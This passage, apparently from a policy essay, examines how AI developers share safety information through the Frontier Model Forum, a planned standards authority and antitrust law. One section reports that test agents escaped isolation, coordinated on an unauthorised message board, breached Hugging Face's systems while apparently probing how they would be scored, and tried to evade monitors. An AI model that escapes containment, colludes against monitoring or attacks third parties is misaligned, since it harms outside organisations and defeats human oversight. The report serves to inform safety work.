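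The trouble can also come from the supplier. In 2026, Musk's SpaceX acquired Cursor, a programming tool that offered models from several developers. OpenAI said in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models in November because it was not confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the companies reached a new agreement in December, with stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Programmers kept their access but could not rely on it for more than three months.

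### Reports on the Hugging Face breach

Developers can also learn from each other's accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. OpenAI later gave METR and other outside evaluators deeper access.

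METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

Another developer could use this without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. It could check whether its own agents can reach each other during a test, and whether its monitoring software reads one agent's work at a time and so might miss a plan spread over hundreds of them. It could also ask how soon it would notice a breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely cause until 20 July.

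The first disclosure may have been useful even before anyone published the details, because it prompted other companies to search their own records. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face breach. The timing suggests a connection, although some companies may have begun searching earlier.

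Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an October 2026 publication in which OpenAI tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable those systems. If developers shared such recordings, each could check whether its own monitors would have flagged the incidents. Publishing the recordings would also give attackers worked examples, so developers might prefer to share them privately.

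Nobody checks whether other AI developers act on a published report, the way INPO's inspectors do at nuclear plants. A company that publishes one also takes a legal risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If his count is right, rivals have detailed public accounts of only a few of the accidents they could learn from. The suit may make more of them public, but it may also persuade other companies to write less down.

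## Industry bodies, standards and competition law

Six AI developers can privately warn each other about dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a second body to write common safety standards. Both projects bring competitors together in private, which can help them protect the public but also help them form a cartel.

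### The Frontier Model Forum

Members fund the Frontier Model Forum, and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum does not lobby. To join, a company must be able to build or deploy leading models at scale and must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing risks. It must also support the Forum's work financially for at least three years and show that its safety reviews could delay a release, according to the Forum's *Membership* page.

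The Forum calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Some Chinese models would probably qualify, since the best of them usually trail the leaders by less than a year. But all six members are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The last column of this table gives hypothetical examples of what Alder might pass on to Birch.

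| Category | Examples from the Forum | What Alder might report |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | A form of words that makes several companies' models stop refusing |
| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an attack | Internet addresses used by a group that tried to steal its weights |
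| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | A new model's unexpected skill at attacking power stations |

The agreement covers what models can do and how people might abuse them, but not how to make models more capable, so Alder would keep error replay to itself. The agreement probably wouldn't cover Alder's discovery that error replay makes models memorise addresses either, because the Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers and a privacy leak is an ordinary fault.

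The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits members to nine uses of the information they receive, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and generating artificial training data to fix a known safety problem. This limit would be hard to enforce. If Alder warns that its next model is alarmingly good at hacking, Birch can prepare a test for the same skill, but it also learns how far Alder has progressed. In the race models, that knowledge can make a close competitor take fewer precautions.

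The public learns little about the exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. It plans to share more tools that it considers too sensitive to publish.

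The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its updates do not describe any of them or give the number of warnings. A comment on LessWrong, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how it is enforced. It also suggests that a company's lawyers might let researchers share work with rivals even when they would never approve its publication. Publishing a jailbreak that still works would be reckless, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how many led to repairs without helping attackers.

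The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. If telling five competitors about a near miss also obliged Alder to tell a regulator, Alder might tell nobody. This concern is reasonable, and the nuclear industry had it too. But a broad definition of "near miss" would let companies discuss a serious failure among themselves without telling the government.

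### Sharing evidence of copying

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about suspected distillation. Two months later the Forum's executive director told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the copier then releases the weights, criminals can use those abilities freely (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

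The exchange also protects the members' revenue. Suppose Alder blocks an account that is collecting its model's answers in bulk. The account's owner can still go to Birch and produce a cheap model that takes customers from both companies, so Alder gains when Birch catches the copier too. Alder gives up almost nothing by explaining how to detect copying, because customers do not choose a chatbot for its maker's skill at this. In von Hippel's game, $H$ is large and $\Delta R$ is close to zero.

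The companies would therefore have reason to cooperate against distillation even if it posed no danger to the public. We can infer little from their cooperation about whether they would share a safety method that attracts customers.

Meserole asked the government to clarify what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Alder can probably tell Birch about suspicious traffic without much legal risk. But if the two companies also agree not to sell to a particular Chinese developer, they are jointly refusing to serve a competitor, which antitrust lawyers call a group boycott. Each company could refuse alone with much less risk.

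### The planned standards authority

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a working group was considering well-known people for chief executive.

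According to later reports relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. If Alder joined, it would test each new model to the common standard, report a breach like the one at Hugging Face in a standard form, and choose an auditor from an approved list. The reports did not explain what would happen if Alder refused.

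The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects and fines firms, and can put them out of business by expelling them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Members of the public outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

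The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a law to back it, the authority could not force anyone to join or stay.

An AI authority with no government agency overseeing it would also lose some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions, normally a plain violation, because Congress had given the SEC power over the rates. In a 1963 case, the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer and refused to tell him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the exchange lost. An AI authority without government oversight would be in a similar position if it refused to certify an auditor and gave no reason.

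In the Fortune opinion article *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits in place of a regulator controlled by the White House. A private authority would be harder for a president to control. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for it and choose its leaders, it will not be independent of the companies it is supposed to judge.

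Nobody has announced whether Meta, xAI or Microsoft would join the authority, whether small developers could afford to, or how votes would be divided. Developers of open-weight models would need to know whether a standard could require something they cannot do, such as withdrawing a model after release. Membership might also become compulsory in practice if insurers or large customers refused to deal with non-members.

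As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, and no major news organisation appears to have reported one. Two looser arrangements were further along. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Ten companies and several governments backed the Paris call, a declaration that includes a promise to follow common technical standards (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

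| Arrangement | Companies | What they do or promise | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American developers | Share warnings in private | Not public |
| Standards authority | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Test models and report incidents to common standards; use certified auditors | Undecided |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Use internal controls and outside auditors | None; it is voluntary |
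| Paris call | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Allow some independent tests and follow common standards | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row, so they could report the same incident in several ways. The auditors will start work before the authority has written any standards for them to apply. One auditor might pass a model that another would fail, and customers could not tell which was stricter.

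### What competitors may agree on

The main American law against cartels, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself has not made an agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Anthropic needed no permission from a competition authority to do that. If OpenAI had promised to wait in return, the two companies would have made the kind of agreement the Sherman Act covers.

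Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or simply produce less. For most other agreements, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The table shows how this would probably apply to Alder and Birch.

| What Alder and Birch do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
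| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Low | Both can offer a safer product |
| Run the same safety test and publish the scores | Low | Customers can compare the models |
| Write a minimum safety standard | Moderate | It may exclude competitors, especially if they had no say in it |
| Tell each other their planned prices or release dates | High | Each can relax if it knows the other is not about to move |
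| Agree not to release a new model before June | Very high | Customers lose the benefit of competition until June |

An agreement between competitors to delay new models can increase their revenue as well as improve safety. Suppose Alder and Birch each take in $500 million a month, and releasing their new models would force both to cut prices by a fifth without selling any more. If they delay for six months, each company takes in $600 million more than it otherwise would. The delay might also prevent a terrible accident, but it would be just as profitable if there were no danger. An official cannot tell from the agreement alone which reason mattered to the companies.

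Safety is also a weaker defence than it sounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. Companies may defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition, but only Congress can decide that competition itself is too dangerous. The argument that AI developers in a race will neglect safety is very similar, so it works better as a case for a new law than as a defence in court. An agreement to wait briefly, such as for two weeks while every developer repairs the same flaw, might do better in court because it is easier to justify as part of the repair.

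Sharing safety technology can be part of a cartel. In 1969 the American government accused the country's main car makers of delaying equipment that reduced pollution. They had agreed to share their patents on it for free and, the government alleged, to install it only when all of them were ready. No company could then gain by inventing a better device first, so $\Delta R$ in von Hippel's game was zero. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

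In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after several German car makers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had met to discuss technical standards, and some of those discussions were lawful. AI developers could make the same mistake if they set a minimum safety standard together and then agreed not to exceed it.

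### The guidance that disappeared

American companies used to have official guidelines on collaborating with competitors, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department published in 2000 with worked examples. Under the guidelines' "safety zones", the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. They would also normally accept joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work.

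Both agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking lawyers whether existing law was enough for AI safety cooperation or whether companies needed clearer guidance.

The withdrawal did not change the law. The old safety zones would not have protected a joint slowdown anyway, because they excluded agreements that courts condemn automatically, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have exceeded the 20 per cent limit. The loss matters more for ordinary exchanges. A cautious lawyer who could once point to a published example now has to rely on court decisions about other industries, and may advise the safety team against the exchange.

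### An exemption, a safe harbour or a law

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes the exemption as a narrow waiver to let leading developers coordinate on safety standards. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies can already write safety standards together if they are careful, whereas a joint slowdown would probably be illegal without an exemption.

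OpenAI considers an exemption unnecessary. That view is easy to defend for warnings and common tests, but much harder to defend for an agreed delay. American specialists quoted by Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, feared that a collective slowdown could be an unlawful agreement. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, so the risk of being sued is real. The accusation is not proof, and chief executives who praise each other's essays have not necessarily agreed to anything.

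Some proposals would create a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow set conditions and leaves everyone else under the ordinary law. Congress did something similar in 1984. Under that law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project pay only actual damages if they later lose a lawsuit, instead of triple damages, and the court must weigh the project's benefits. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. Copying the 2004 law would therefore protect the planned authority but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

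A competition-law safe harbour for AI developers could cover the sharing of warnings, tests and incident reports, and exclude information about prices, customers and release dates. It would give cautious lawyers the kind of assurance they lost in 2024, when US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, but it would not permit the slowdown that Dario Amodei wants.

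FTC Chair Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and has warned that doing both could look like "moat digging", or making it harder for competitors to catch up. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* also reports that he doubted their sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has likewise accused the leading developers of protecting their position. Cohere competes with them and so has an interest in the argument, though it signed the Paris call's promise to follow common standards.

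In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to consider compulsory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the makers of many small, specialised models cannot.

His objection applies much more to the audits than to the pause, which would mainly affect companies whose models are good enough to do AI research. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months, and competitors could use a 90-day pause, about half that time, to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose the pause unless it expected Congress to pass only the audits.

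Asking for a law also avoids the antitrust problem. American companies may lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors, and a company that waits 90 days because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. The same reasoning applies to the limits proposed in a memo that OpenAI published on 30 November, which argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A private agreement between the companies on such a limit would look very much like a cartel, but if Congress set it, they would only be obeying the law.

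### What the law already makes developers disclose

California law and the EU AI Act already require developers to disclose some information. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts these binding duties with the voluntary federal process in the United States. The EU Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and a summary of the risk assessment for each new leading model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Through these laws, Birch would learn how Alder manages danger and decides whether a model is safe enough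 to release, but not how to build one like it. The AI Office can ask for technical documents about training, so Alder might have to describe error replay to it, but the office would have to keep trade secrets confidential. In California, Alder could remove trade secrets from what it published.
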